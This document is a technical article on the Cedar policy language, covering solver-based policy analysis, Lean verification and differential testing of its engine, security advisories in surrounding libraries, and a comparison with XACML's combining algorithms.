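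Both rules start with the quantifier "for every". A team's identifier can be any string, so there are infinitely many possible teams, and the solver can't check them one at a time. It needs a general argument, and no procedure can always find one for formulas of this kind. In practice, according to Cutler and colleagues, the solver may time out or return "unknown".

Their solution relies on Cedar expressions having no loops, so each expression can look at only a limited number of entities, which they call its footprint. The compiler finds the footprint by collecting every part of the expression that stands for an entity. In the example, the footprint is A and B. A footprint can also include entities whose identity isn't known in advance. For a rule that tests `principal in resource.readers`, the footprint is the principal, the resource and the resource's group of readers.

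The compiler writes out the rules for the footprint alone, which Cutler and colleagues call grounding. For A and B this gives four statements without quantifiers:

```
A is not in anc(A)
B is not in anc(B)
if B is in anc(A), then anc(B) is a subset of anc(A)
if A is in anc(B), then anc(A) is a subset of anc(B)
```

The false alarm can no longer occur. If A is in B, then by the third statement every group that contains B also contains A. If B is also in A, then A is one of those groups, so A contains itself, which contradicts the first statement. The solver therefore reports that the expression can never be true.

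The solver can still assign impossible memberships to entities outside the footprint. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) gives an example from an imaginary online learning platform. One policy lets anyone take introductory computer science courses, and the solver checks whether it denies every request. The solver finds a course called "Lean 101" that the policy allows, but its function also makes a category called "All" a member of itself. That category doesn't appear in the policy, so no grounded rule applies to it.

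Torlak's method repairs this before showing the counterexample. It keeps the solver's memberships for entities in the footprint and removes all group memberships from the others. The "All" category then belongs to no group, which is valid. The policies never test the removed memberships, so the decision stays the same.

The method also has to produce a finite entity store, although the solver's functions cover infinitely many entities. The solver describes each function as a short table with a default answer for everything else, so the method can build the store from the entities named in the policies, the request and these tables. The result is an ordinary Cedar request and entity store, so a developer can run it through the engine and see the same decision.

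### Asking about the size of a refund

The shop wants to know whether every refund its policies allow is above $0 and at most $100. One way to ask is through containment, the property that everything one policy set allows is also allowed by another. The shop writes its requirement as a separate policy:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"IssueRefund",
  resource
) when {
  context.amount > 0 && context.amount <= 100
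};
```

This policy is only for comparison. Loading it into the engine would let every agent and employee refund up to $100 on any order recorded as undisputed.

The analysis looks for a request that the shop's real policies allow and the comparison policy denies. The solver finds one:

```
principal: Agent::"a"
action:    Action::"IssueRefund"
resource:  Order::"b"
context:   { amount: -50, customer: Customer::"c" }
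```

The solver also supplies an entity store in which agent "a" is in the support team, order "b" belongs to customer "c", and the order's "disputed" attribute is false. The identifiers and the exact amount are arbitrary; zero or any other negative number would also work as the amount.

The refund permit requires an amount of no more than 100, and −50 meets that condition, so the engine would allow this request. The payment software might then reject the amount or charge the customer $50. The policy author probably never considered negative refunds, and a tester who tried only $80, $100 and $101 would miss this case.

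The solver example in the background section included "amount > 0" as a fact that holds for every refund. A Cedar schema can't express this fact, because its grammar lets an author declare an amount as a `Long` but not set a minimum or maximum. Either the policy has to include the lower limit, or the software that builds the request has to enforce it. This matters in practice with an AI agent, because the model writes the arguments of its tool calls and could produce a negative amount by mistake or at an attacker's request.

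The shop repairs the permit's conditions:

```
when {
  context.amount > 0 &&
  context.amount <= 100 &&
  resource.customer == context.customer
};
```

When the shop asks the same question again, the solver would need an amount that satisfies both of these lines:

```
amount > 0 and amount <= 100
not (amount > 0 and amount <= 100)
```

No number can meet these conditions, so the solver reports that the formula is unsatisfiable. This proves that the policies allow no refund outside the limits, for any agent or order. The shop would repeat the check for employees because their requests belong to a separate request environment.

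The shop could instead have added a forbid policy for amounts of zero or less. That would pass the same check and would also cover any permit the shop adds later.

### The theorem behind the answer

The solver's answer is useful only if the formula means the same as the policies. Let *P* be the shop's policies and *Q* the comparison policy. Let allow(*P*) and allow(*Q*) be their formulas, and let *H* be the grounded rules about groups. The theorem for containment is:

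```
H ∧ allow(P) ∧ ¬allow(Q)  is unsatisfiable

     if and only if

for every well-formed input x that fits the schema:
     P allows x  ⇒  Q allows x
```

In words, the solver finds no solution exactly when *Q* allows every valid request that *P* allows. Soundness means that if the solver finds no solution, no refund outside the limits can pass. Completeness means that if it finds one, there is a real request that *P* allows and *Q* denies.

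An input consists of a request and an entity store. In Cedar's Lean documentation, an input is well formed if the groups contain no cycles, membership is transitive, and the store includes every entity that the policies, the request or other entities refer to. Torlak explains that without this last condition almost any interesting property would fail, because there could always be an input that lacks an entity a policy needs.

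In 2024, Cutler and colleagues had proved soundness and completeness on paper, but the Lean proof was still under way. Torlak reports that the Lean proof is now finished and covers the whole language as of Cedar 4.4. The 2024 work had no method for turning the solver's infinite functions into a finite entity store, so nobody could prove that every counterexample corresponded to a real request. Torlak's extraction method produces that finite store, which makes the proof possible.

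An earlier attempt in Dafny, another language for checked proofs, produced about 8,000 lines for part of Cedar. Each step had to deal with the evaluator, the compiler and the solver's choices all at once, which made the proof hard to maintain. Torlak split the main theorem into two simpler properties, where *e* is a Cedar expression, *S* is the set of unknowns and *I* is one choice of values for them:

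```
fill in I after compiling e with S
   =  compile e with S after filling in I

compile e with known values only
   =  evaluate e with those values
```

For the refund limit, the compiler turns `context.amount <= 100` into a formula with an unknown amount, and putting 80 into that formula gives true. By the top property, putting 80 in before compiling gives the same result. By the bottom property, compiling with a known amount gives the same result as the engine, so the engine also returns true. Together, the two properties show that the formula and the engine agree for every choice of values, and combining them takes four lines in Lean.

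Torlak counts about 21,700 lines of proof for roughly 2,200 lines of program, and 505 hours of work on the proofs compared with 158 on the program. Later additions could reuse much of this work. Writing and proving five complete analyses, including containment and equivalence, took one working day.

The theorem assumes that the solver is correct. According to a presentation on Lean, the program that writes the formulas in the solver's input language is also trusted rather than proved correct. A bug in either could produce a false proof. A false counterexample is easier to catch, because anyone can run its request through the engine.

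### The question asked and the data supplied

A proof covers only the property that someone asked about, which in the refund check is the amount. If the shop deleted the condition that the order must belong to the customer being served, the check would still succeed, even though an agent could then refund $100 on a stranger's order. A policy set that denies every request would also pass, since it allows no refund outside the limits. The shop would also need to check, for example, whether an agent can ever refund another customer's order and whether the policies allow any refunds at all.

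The answer also depends on the schema, which determines the inputs the proof covers. Suppose the shop declares "disputed" as a required attribute and keeps the original dispute rule. It then asks whether the policies ever allow a refund on an order not recorded as undisputed. The solver finds no such case, which is correct for every order that fits the schema. Order 1003, the imported order with no "disputed" attribute, does not fit the schema, and the engine still allows a refund on it.

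If the shop instead declares the attribute optional, the proof covers orders like 1003. If the author then passes validation by writing `resource has disputed && resource.disputed` and asks the same question, the solver returns an order without the attribute. The analysis is more useful when the schema allows for messy data than when it describes the data the shop would like to have.

Even data that fits the schema can be false. If the application leaves out helper-7's membership of the "suspended" team, helper-7 still gets its refund approved, even though the proof that suspended agents can't issue refunds remains correct. A proof also remains correct when the policy's author meant an amount in dollars and the payment software reads it in pounds. Under Cedar's security guide, the application's developers are responsible for writing a schema that models their data correctly and for keeping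 attackers from changing the data used for decisions.

### Speed, tools and scale

Cutler and colleagues measured how long it takes to check a refactoring, a rewrite that should leave every decision unchanged. They used three example applications, which were TinyTodo and models of GitHub's repository permissions and Google Drive's document permissions. In each, they split policies that listed several actions into policies with one action each, then used the solver to determine whether the old and new sets were equivalent.

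They also created a buggy version by adding a new action to the schema as a member of an existing one. A policy with `action in [Action::"writeRepository"]` covers the new member, but one with `action == Action::"writeRepository"` doesn't, so the rewrite removes a permission. The table gives the median translation time, then the median solver time, in milliseconds over 50 runs.

| Refactoring | GitHub model | Google Drive model | TinyTodo |
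|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 27.1 + 33.8 = 60.9 | 16.4 + 28.9 = 45.3 | 52.2 + 67.4 = 119.6 |
| Buggy | 29.9 + 40.9 = 70.8 | 19.6 + 34.9 = 54.5 | 56.2 + 77.3 = 133.5 |

Cutler and colleagues give an average of 75.1 milliseconds, which fits the three correct cases. The buggy cases take longer, about 86 milliseconds on average, mainly because the extra action requires another call to the solver. A developer could run the check after every policy change and barely notice the wait.

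In June 2025, AWS released the compiler and a command-line program as open source under the name Cedar Analysis. The program compares two policy sets and reports, for each request environment, whether the new set is equivalent to the old one, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable. Two sets are incomparable when each allows some requests that the other denies. The program can also check a single set for permits that another permit makes redundant, permits with contradictory conditions, permits that a forbid always overrides, and actions that the policies always deny.

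AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* demonstrates the comparison on a photo-sharing application. The original policy lets users view and comment on their own photos and on other people's public PNG and JPEG files. A developer splits it into a permit for owners, a permit for image files and a forbid for private files. The new version is easier to read and looks equivalent, but the program reports that it is less permissive. Because a forbid overrides every permit, owners can no longer view their own private photos. After the developer moves the privacy test into an "unless" condition on the image permit, the program reports that the two policy sets are equivalent.

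AWS describes the program as a reference implementation for learning and experiments. In November 2025, Cedar's developers published the compiler as a library in Rust, the language of Cedar's engine, so that other programs can run the same checks. Each check can also return a counterexample as a ready-made request and entity store, according to the library's notes (Cedar, 2025). Version 4.11.1 of Cedar's main command-line tool offers eleven checks, including the containment check from the refund example and a check for whether a policy can ever produce an error, which would find the overflow in the $500 cap that the validator misses.

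Torlak tested a demonstration tool on eight example applications that Cedar's developers had published to teach people how to write policies. The tool checked whether any policy always or never applies, whether one policy makes another redundant, and whether two are equivalent. The median query took less than 20 milliseconds to generate and less than 40 to solve. The tool reported two possible mistakes in each of three applications. AWS now runs a Rust version of the analyses in an internal service.

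The largest of these applications has only 15 policies, and its 448 queries took seven seconds in total. Comparing every pair of policies takes longer as the set grows, because 15 policies make 105 pairs and 100 policies make 4,950, for each request environment where they all apply. A single containment question doesn't require these pairwise comparisons, but its formula still grows with each policy, and the number of rules about groups can grow with the square of the footprint. Torlak's results therefore don't show how the analysis would perform on a company's set of several hundred policies.

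Zelkova, an older AWS system, translates the access policies for AWS's own cloud services into formulas and runs a billion times a day, which suggests that this kind of analysis can at least handle a great many questions. But its policy language is much simpler than Cedar's, with no entity store or group hierarchy, and Torlak notes that Zelkova's analysis is sound but not complete.

Cedar guarantees that the solver will eventually finish, but not that it will finish soon. The source code of Cedar's command-line tool sets a 60-second limit when the user supplies their own copy of the solver. If time runs out, the user has neither a proof nor a counterexample, so the question remains open.

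The tool also checks only one request environment per run, so checking all four of the shop's environments takes four runs. More seriously, it ignores policy templates, though it prints a warning when a policy set contains them. If PhotoFlash created a policy from a template each time a user shared an album, the tool would check the operators' rules but miss every permission the users had granted. The site would have to write those permissions out as ordinary policies before running the analysis.

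## How Cedar's own code was checked: verification-guided development

The shop's proof that no refund exceeds $100 relies on a definition of Cedar written in Lean, but the engine that decides real refunds is a separate program written in Rust. If the two disagree about a request, the engine could approve a refund that the proof rules out. Such a fault would affect every application that uses the engine, however good its policies are.

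*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how Cedar's developers check its code, using a process they call verification-guided development. They write a short model of each core component in Lean and prove that it has the properties they want. They write the production code separately in Rust. Differential random testing then runs the model and the production code on the same random inputs, and any disagreement means that one of them has a bug. The parser, which reads the text of a policy, has no model. For parts like this, the developers use property-based testing, which checks on random inputs that the code obeys a general rule.

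### A model short enough to read

Each model is an executable Lean function. The authorizer combines the results of individual policies into a decision. Its model is only a few lines long, so a reader can compare it with the decision rules in the language guide in a minute or two. The table gives the published size of each part in lines of code.

| Component | Lean model | Lean proofs | Production Rust |
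|---|---|---|---|
| Custom sets and maps | 244 | 681 | none |
| Evaluator and authorizer | 897 | 347 | 4,877 |
| Validator | 532 | 4,686 | 6,702 |
| Parser | none | none | 4,114 |
| Total | 1,673 | 5,714 | 15,693 |

The Rust code is longer partly because it includes optimizations and helpful error messages. The developers didn't model the parser because Lean had no library for generating parsers, and they weren't sure what they could usefully prove about a parser.

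Cedar's developers wrote the first models in Dafny and moved them to Lean in October 2023. In its proposal for the move, Cedar (2023) described Lean as better suited to proofs about the language as a whole, such as the proof about the validator. AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development* adds that Lean runs the models quickly and that its users have to trust only the kernel, a small program that checks every step of a proof. Other programmers have written their own proof checkers, and Lean's *Test "cedar"* lists at least six that accept the Cedar proofs. The exported proofs and their supporting libraries run to 15.9 million lines.

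The developers had proved seven properties by 2024:

| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Forbid wins | If a request satisfies any forbid, the authorizer denies it. |
| Default deny | If a request satisfies no permit, the authorizer denies it. |
| Explicit allow | If the authorizer allows a request, the request satisfies some permit. |
| Order independence | Reordering or repeating policies never changes the decision. |
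| Sound slicing | The policies that slicing selects give the same decision as the full set. |
| Validation soundness | A policy that passes validation never causes a type error. |
| Termination | Every Cedar function finishes. |

Lean checks each step of the short proof that a satisfied forbid policy always results in deny. The proof assumes that some forbid in the policy set is satisfied, then replaces the call to the authorizer with the authorizer's definition. The definition starts by collecting the satisfied forbids. This collection can't be empty, so the test for allow fails and the result is deny.

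Default deny and explicit allow are equivalent, since every decision is either allow or deny. An authorizer that refused every request would satisfy all seven properties as listed. It therefore matters that people can also read the model, which defines when a request is allowed.

Proving validation soundness took far more work. AWS puts it at 18 person-days, and it accounts for most of the proof code. The developers found four bugs in the validator. Lean requires a proof that every recursive function terminates, and when the developers tried to supply one for the validator, they discovered that the validator would run forever on certain inputs. They found the other three bugs while trying to prove soundness.

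### Random inputs that reach the core logic

These proofs cover the Lean model, not the Rust code. To check that the two agree, the developers generate millions of random policies, entity stores and requests, and compare the results from Lean and Rust. The Lean model is fast enough for this, as its authorizer takes a median of 6 microseconds per test, compared with 10 for the Rust version.

Useful inputs are hard to generate because the policy, entity store and request have to fit together. A program that generates each one independently might produce a permit that reads `resource.color` and a request about an order with no such attribute. The permit causes an error, so the model and the engine both skip it and return Deny. If most tests end this way, agreement between the two is weak evidence that they handle sets, numbers or groups the same way.

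Disselkoen and colleagues avoid this with type-directed generation. Their program first invents a schema, then an entity store that fits the schema, and then a policy and a request that use the entities and attributes in that store. In terms of the shop, one test might look like this:

```
schema:    Order { disputed: Bool }
entities:  Order::"x", with disputed = true
policy:    forbid (principal, action, resource)
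           when { resource.disputed };
request:   a refund on Order::"x"
```

The engine now has to look up the order, read the attribute and apply the forbid. But inputs that always fit the schema never test how the engine handles errors, so a second generator picks real entities and attributes but may combine them wrongly, for example by comparing two orders with "less than".

The developers kept both generators because the type-directed one produced more complicated inputs and found bugs faster. They had hoped the second generator would be enough. Their testing tool, cargo-fuzz, records which lines of code each input reaches and favors inputs that reach new ones, so it might have started producing more well-typed conditions on its own, but it didn't do this well enough.

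Tests that reach every line of code aren't sufficient either. In a typical run, 35.5% of the conditions from the type-directed generator were just the word "true" or "false", which tests almost nothing. The developers added a generator for expressions of all types, and the share of these constants among its Boolean expressions was 9.7%.

In 2024, the developers tested each target for six hours a day on four virtual processors. They chose six hours arbitrarily, although by the end of that time the tests were reaching little or no new code. In the talk *Verifying Cedar Policy's correctness with property-based and differential response testing*, Käldström (2026), one of Cedar's maintainers, gives the nightly run as about 12 hours. The project doesn't release a version unless these tests pass, and a feature stays experimental until it has a Lean model and both kinds of test. Each release therefore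 includes some code that hasn't completed this process. Cedar's documentation for version 4.11.1 lists several experimental features, which programmers have to switch on, and warns that they are unstable.

### What testing found and missed

Testing had uncovered 21 bugs by 2024:

| Rule tested | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Rust and Lean authorizers agree | 6 |
| Rust and Lean validators agree | 4 |
| Printing a policy and parsing it again gives the same policy | 6 |
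| The same, with automatic formatting in between | 2 |
| The parser handles random bytes safely | 0 |
| Validated policies never cause type errors | 3 |

None of the six authorizer bugs involved how permits and forbids combine, and a separate test of that logic with many simple policies found no bugs. Four involved IP addresses. In one, the Rust code accepted addresses with octal (base 8) numbers, while the model rejected them. Software that reads octal takes 010 to mean 8, so a policy could treat 010.0.0.1 as 8.0.0.1 while another program on the network treats it as 10.0.0.1. The model was wrong in at least one case, where it rejected "::", a valid short form of an IPv6 address. Testing also exposed a bug in an outside package that Cedar used to read IP addresses, and the developers eventually replaced the package with their own code.

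In an early, unreleased version of Cedar, the model and the Rust code also disagreed about the length of a string, because the function for it counted different things in each. The word "café" has four characters but usually takes up five bytes, so a policy with a limit of four could allow it in one version and refuse it in the other. The developers dropped the function because they decided that having several reasonable ways to count would confuse people.

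Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that random testing missed. Three involved inputs that the generators failed to produce or were very unlikely to produce, three involved malformed policies or schemas that the generators didn't methodically create, and three were in functions that the tests never called. The first group includes the endless loop in the validator, which was found through proof.

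The most worrying of the nine is a bug in how the Rust evaluator handled `in`, the operator that tests group membership. If the engine wrongly evaluated helper-7 as outside the "suspended" team, the forbid policy on that team's refunds would not apply, regardless of what the shop had proved about suspended agents. The developers fixed this before Cedar became open source, but it shows that the random tests can miss a bug in a central operation.

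More testing reduces this risk slowly. At ten million random inputs a day, it would take about 270 years on average to hit a bug that one input in a trillion triggers. The tool shortens this by favoring inputs that reach untested code, but an attacker who can read the source doesn't have to search at random.

### Proving the Rust code directly

Disselkoen and colleagues considered two ways to replace this testing with proof. One was to write the whole engine in Lean, prove that the fast version matches the simple model, and run the C code that Lean's compiler produces. They rejected this because few programmers know Lean, it lacks many useful libraries, and tracing a failure could mean stepping through generated C code. C also lacks Rust's protection against memory errors, so a bug in Lean's compiler could create a security hole.

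The other was to write only in Rust and prove the Rust code correct with a tool such as Verus. The programmer gives Verus the code, a specification and hints for the proof, and Verus uses an SMT solver to check that the code meets the specification for every input. For Cedar, the specification could say this, in simplified notation:

```
function is_authorized(request, policies, entities)
  ensures  result = model(request, policies, entities)
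```

In 2024, the developers judged that such tools weren't ready. The tools couldn't handle much of Rust's standard library, supported only some styles of code, sometimes struggled with large programs, and limited which properties one could state. The team would probably have had to rewrite code awkwardly at each release to keep the proofs working. A specification for these tools would probably also have been less readable than the Lean model.

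AI has since made it much easier to prove properties of real code. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs are about the compiled code, which avoids the problem of unsupported Rust features. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that random testing of the same libraries had missed.

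Most of these proofs establish less than Cedar needs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they show a program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, on inputs under 64 megabytes. They also assume a particular model of Linux and of RISC-V, a type of processor. Cedar's security guide states that the engine uses only the safe subset of Rust, which already prevents memory errors. But the engine could run without any of these failures and still give the wrong decision.

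The method may extend to decisions, however, because it turns existing random tests into statements to prove. Cedar's differential tests check that the engine and the model return the same result. A proof that this check never fails would show that they agree on every input up to the size limit. OpenNET reports that, in the same project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard. This proof covers correct results as well as crashes.

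Other work removes more of the practical obstacles. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a machine-checked proof covering a complete Linux program compiled for x86, the processor type that far more real systems use. For proofs of Rust source code, *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?* (2026) observes that research on language models and Verus has concentrated on writing the hints. *KVerus* (2026) is a system for generating such proofs.

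*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that the hard part is now deciding what to prove. It cites research in which language models wrote Verus specifications that accepted wrong outputs and rejected correct ones. Other models, acting as judges, missed a quarter of these failures. Cedar is better placed than most software here because its developers already have a readable specification and have proved properties of it.

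The 2024 argument that the tools aren't capable enough is therefore much weaker now. The argument about maintenance may still hold, because someone, or some AI system, would have to update the proof whenever the Rust code changed, and a proof about compiled code could need updating even when only the compiler changed. Cedar's engine is also probably larger than a program of 18,000 instructions. In Käldström's account from April 2026, Cedar still used testing to check the engine against the model.

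### Security flaws around the engine

Five security advisories from 2026 on Cedar software all concern code outside the Rust engine. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence about the engine, since an advisory exists only if somebody finds and reports a flaw. The engine has had ordinary bugs. AWS says Cedar's developers made several incompatible changes after Cedar 2 to fix bugs and simplify the language, including a change to `isInRange`, the function that tests whether an IP address is in a given range.

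One advisory affects a separate engine written in Go, which Käldström says was made feasible by the Rust engine's millions of saved tests. Aikido (2026), a security company, reports that versions 0.3.2 to 1.4.0 of the Go engine applied time zones backwards. A permission that expires at 17:00 in a zone two hours ahead of UTC should end at 15:00 UTC, but the Go engine would keep it open until 19:00 UTC. Comparing the Go code with a correct model on random dates would very likely have caught this, since almost any date with a time zone gives the wrong answer. But according to Cedar's notes for the Go engine, version 0.3.2 introduced dates and times before their formal analysis was complete.

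Three more flaws were in CedarJava, which lets Java programs call the Rust engine. OSV's *CVE-2026-55773* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a function that turned a value into policy text without escaping quotation marks. If an application used it to build policies from a user's input, an attacker could add `|| true` to a permit to make it unconditional, or `&& false` to a forbid to disable it. The developers already tested the Rust code by printing a policy, parsing it and checking that nothing had changed. The same test on the Java function would probably have found the missing escapes.

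Random testing would have been less likely to find the flaw described in OSV's *CVE-2026-55772* (2026). CedarJava sends data to the engine as JSON, in which a record whose only key is `__entity` stands for a reference to an entity. CedarJava didn't stop applications from using that key in ordinary records. If the keys came from a user, for instance in tags attached to a file, an attacker could make the engine treat an ordinary record as an entity reference. A generator of random strings would almost never produce `__entity` unless the developers included it deliberately. In an agent system, the model could write such a key itself if a tool accepts arguments with arbitrary names.

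Mondoo's *CVE-2026-55771* covers the remaining Java flaw, an equality check that returned false when it compared an identifier with itself. The flaw affected only applications that used the check in their own code, not the engine's decisions. A property-based test that every identifier equals itself would have found it at once.

The fifth flaw was in an add-on for Express, a framework for web applications. In the example from OSV's *CVE-2026-49473* (2026), only administrators may list all users at `/users`, but any logged-in person may view a single user at an address like `/users/42`. When an attacker requests `/users/?x=1`, the add-on mistakes `?x=1` for a user's identifier and checks in Cedar whether the attacker may view a single user, which Cedar allows. But Express ignores everything after the question mark and returns the full list.

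The engine and its Lean model would return the same decision for the request they received, so testing one against the other could not reveal this mistake. A test comparing the add-on's choice of action with the page that Express runs could have revealed it, if the test included addresses with question marks. Version 0.3.0 of the add-on fixes the flaw, and applications on older versions can clean up addresses before passing them to the add-on.

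## XACML and Rego compared with Cedar

Cedar's developers could write a short, readable model of the language partly because they left so much out. Two older languages, XACML and Rego, include much of what Cedar omits. XACML (eXtensible Access Control Markup Language) is a standard from OASIS, an industry consortium that began work on it in 2001 and released version 3.0 in 2013. Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source engine that dates from 2015 and, like Cedar, belongs to the CNCF. Both can express the shop's refund rule and a good deal that Cedar can't, but neither guarantees, as Cedar does, that a solver can analyze its policies exactly.

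### How XACML organizes permissions

A large company enforces access rules in many places, such as its mail system and remote-access servers, and its legal, finance and personnel departments may each own some of the rules. When staff configure each system separately, changing a rule is expensive, and it is almost impossible to see which protections the company has overall. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017) gives these problems as the reason for a common policy language.

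XACML arranges permissions in three layers. A rule has an effect, either Permit or Deny, and can have a condition. A policy contains rules, and a policy set contains policies and other policy sets. Each layer can have a target, a simple test that limits which requests it covers, much like the scope of a Cedar policy. Every policy and policy set specifies a combining algorithm, which merges the results of its parts into one.

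A Cedar engine returns either allow or deny, while an XACML engine has four possible answers:

| Answer | When a rule returns it |
|---|---|
| Permit | The target matches, the condition is true and the effect is Permit. |
| Deny | The target matches, the condition is true and the effect is Deny. |
| NotApplicable | The target doesn't match or the condition is false. |
| Indeterminate | An error, such as a missing attribute, prevents evaluation. |

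Policies and policy sets use the same four answers, so the enforcement point must handle NotApplicable. OASIS strongly recommends refusing the request, but notes that many web servers let it through. Letting it through is risky because several spellings of a web address can lead to the same page. If an attacker finds a spelling that the policy's author didn't anticipate, no rule matches and the server delivers the page. The flaw in Cedar's add-on for Express came from a similar mismatch.

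An XACML engine can also fetch data while evaluating a request. If a rule needs an order's dispute status, the engine can get it from a component connected to the shop's database. With Cedar, the application has to work out beforehand which entities the policies will need.

### The refund rule in Cedar, ALFA and XACML

Here are the shop's two Cedar policies, including the lower limit on the amount that the solver showed was missing:

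```
permit (
  principal in Team::"support-agents",
  action == Action::"IssueRefund",
  resource
) when {
  context.amount > 0 && context.amount <= 100 &&
  resource.customer == context.customer
};

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"IssueRefund",
  resource
) when { resource.disputed };
```

ALFA, the Abbreviated Language for Authorization, is a compact notation for XACML. According to Axiomatics' *is ALFA part of the OASIS XACML Technical Committee Series of Standards*, one of the company's own staff, Pablo Giambiagi, developed it as a lighter alternative to XML. In ALFA, the shop could write:

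```
policy refunds {
  target clause Attributes.action == "IssueRefund"
  apply denyOverrides

  rule refundPermit {
    permit
    target clause Attributes.team == "support-agents"
    condition Attributes.amount > 0
      && Attributes.amount <= 100
      && Attributes.orderCustomer == Attributes.customer
  }
  rule disputeRule {
    deny
    condition booleanOneAndOnly(Attributes.disputed)
  }
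}
```

XACML's own format is XML. This is the same policy with shortened identifiers and only the $100 limit written out:

```
<Policy PolicyId="refunds"
        RuleCombiningAlgId="deny-overrides">
  <Target> ... </Target>
  <Rule RuleId="refundPermit" Effect="Permit">
    <Target> ... </Target>
    <Condition>
      <Apply FunctionId="and">
        <Apply FunctionId="integer-less-than-or-equal">
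          <Apply FunctionId="integer-one-and-only">
            <AttributeDesignator
              Category="action" AttributeId="amount"
              DataType="integer" MustBePresent="true"/>
          </Apply>
          <AttributeValue DataType="integer">
            100
          </AttributeValue>
        </Apply>
        ...
      </Apply>
    </Condition>
  </Rule>
  <Rule RuleId="disputeRule" Effect="Deny"> ... </Rule>
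</Policy>
```

An XACML attribute can have several values, so looking up an attribute returns a collection. The function `integer-one-and-only` extracts the value from the collection and causes an error unless there is exactly one. The real file would be even longer, because the data type shown here as `integer` is written in full as a 40-character web address.

Cedar has built-in support for groups such as teams, while XACML uses attributes instead. With XACML, another program has to list every team the agent belongs to, directly or indirectly, before the engine can compare them.

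### Changing the combining algorithm

The ALFA policy specifies deny-overrides, under which any Deny overrides every Permit. The table shows how other standard algorithms would decide three refund requests under the same two rules. Order 1001 is undisputed, order 1002 is in dispute, and order 1003 has no recorded dispute status.

| Combining algorithm | $80 on order 1002 | $80 on order 1003 | $250 on order 1001 |
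|---|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Deny | Indeterminate | NotApplicable |
| Permit-overrides | Permit | Permit | NotApplicable |
| First-applicable | Permit | Permit | NotApplicable |
| Deny-unless-permit | Permit | Permit | Deny |
| Permit-unless-deny | Deny | Permit | Permit |
| Cedar's fixed rule | Deny | Allow | Deny |

For the disputed order, the refund permit returns Permit and the dispute rule returns Deny. Replacing `denyOverrides` with `permitOverrides` makes the shop pay out, without any change to either rule. First-applicable uses the first rule that applies, so the shop would pay out here but refuse if the dispute rule came first. Permit-unless-deny approves even the $250 refund, because neither rule applies to it.

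Deny-overrides comes closest to Cedar, but it handles order 1003 more cautiously. The engine tracks what a failed rule could have returned. The dispute rule could have changed the outcome by returning Deny, so the overall answer is Indeterminate. If a permit rule fails while another rule returns Permit and none returns Deny, the answer is still Permit. XACML therefore has a built-in version of the compromise described earlier for Cedar, in which the application refuses a request only when the failed policy is a forbid.

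An author can still lose this protection by putting the dispute test in the rule's target without marking the attribute as required. A missing value then fails to match, the rule is NotApplicable, and the shop pays out without any error.

To get a definite answer every time, the shop could place its refund policy inside a policy set that uses deny-unless-permit, which OASIS suggests for the top level. All three requests would then end in Deny. But if someone adds another policy to that set that permits the refund on order 1002, the answer becomes Permit. A security team using XACML has to check every layer above a prohibition to know whether it is final, whereas a satisfied forbid in Cedar is always final.

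### Obligations

XACML policies can also attach obligations and advice to a decision. An obligation is an action the enforcement point must perform when it carries out the decision, such as recording each refund in an audit log. If it can't interpret or fulfill an obligation, it must refuse access. It may ignore advice. In a hospital policy from Axiomatics' *A second example*, a rule denies access to a medical record when there is no care relationship, and its advice gives this as the reason.

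XACML 3.0 defines no standard obligations, so the policy's author and the developers of the enforcement point have to agree on what each one means. The obligations returned for the same request can also vary between runs. Under deny-overrides, the engine may evaluate the rules in any order and can stop at the first Deny. If two rules would deny a request and each has its own obligation, the enforcement point may receive either one. OASIS offers ordered versions of the algorithm for systems where this matters.

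Cedar doesn't support obligations. An application can keep its own list of duties and match them to the determining policies that the engine returns, but Cedar doesn't make the application refuse a request when it can't carry out a duty.

### Why XACML resists exact analysis

The XACML standard requires engines to support about 250 functions, although many of these repeat one operation for different data types. Some allow checks that Cedar can't express. For example, the function `all-of` can check that every purchase in a list cost less than $50, and a regular expression can check that an order number has exactly eight digits. An exact translation into formulas has to reproduce each function, including the errors it can cause.

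No analyzer can determine for every XACML policy whether it ever permits a request, because XACML's integers have no maximum and a policy can multiply one attribute by another. A policy's condition could therefore be any equation made from sums and products of integers, and mathematicians have proved that no procedure can determine for every such equation whether it has a solution. Cedar avoids this problem by limiting integers to 64 bits, which leaves an enormous but finite number of values.

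Companies can also add their own functions and combining algorithms, which an analyzer can't account for unless someone describes them in a form it can use. An optional function, `access-permitted`, lets a policy request another decision from the engine during its own evaluation. OASIS warns that such requests can form loops and overload the engine.

Nested combining algorithms and Indeterminate answers make exact analysis harder but, unlike unlimited arithmetic, don't rule it out. The standard algorithms work with six internal results (Permit, Deny, NotApplicable and three kinds of Indeterminate), so a compiler could translate each algorithm into a formula, though this is laborious and easy to get wrong.

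Earlier analyzers covered only part of XACML. Margrave, which Kathi Fisler and colleagues presented in 2005, represents a policy as a decision diagram, which is like a flowchart of yes-or-no questions with an answer such as Permit or Deny at the end of each path. The tool can combine the diagrams of an old policy and a new one to find the requests on which they differ. Cutler and colleagues describe its analysis as sound, but only for a limited subset of XACML. Diagrams like these treat each test as a separate question, so a tool built on them allows for an amount that is both below $100 and above $500 unless someone adds the fact that this is impossible.

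In 2008, Graham Hughes and Tevfik Bultan translated a different subset of XACML into problems for a SAT solver, a program that works only with variables that are true or false. Cutler and colleagues judge this translation neither sound nor complete, which means it could miss a real fault or report a false one. They also say that other analyses produced partial formal definitions of XACML. Their survey is useful, but they are not neutral because they built Cedar to do better.

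### Rego

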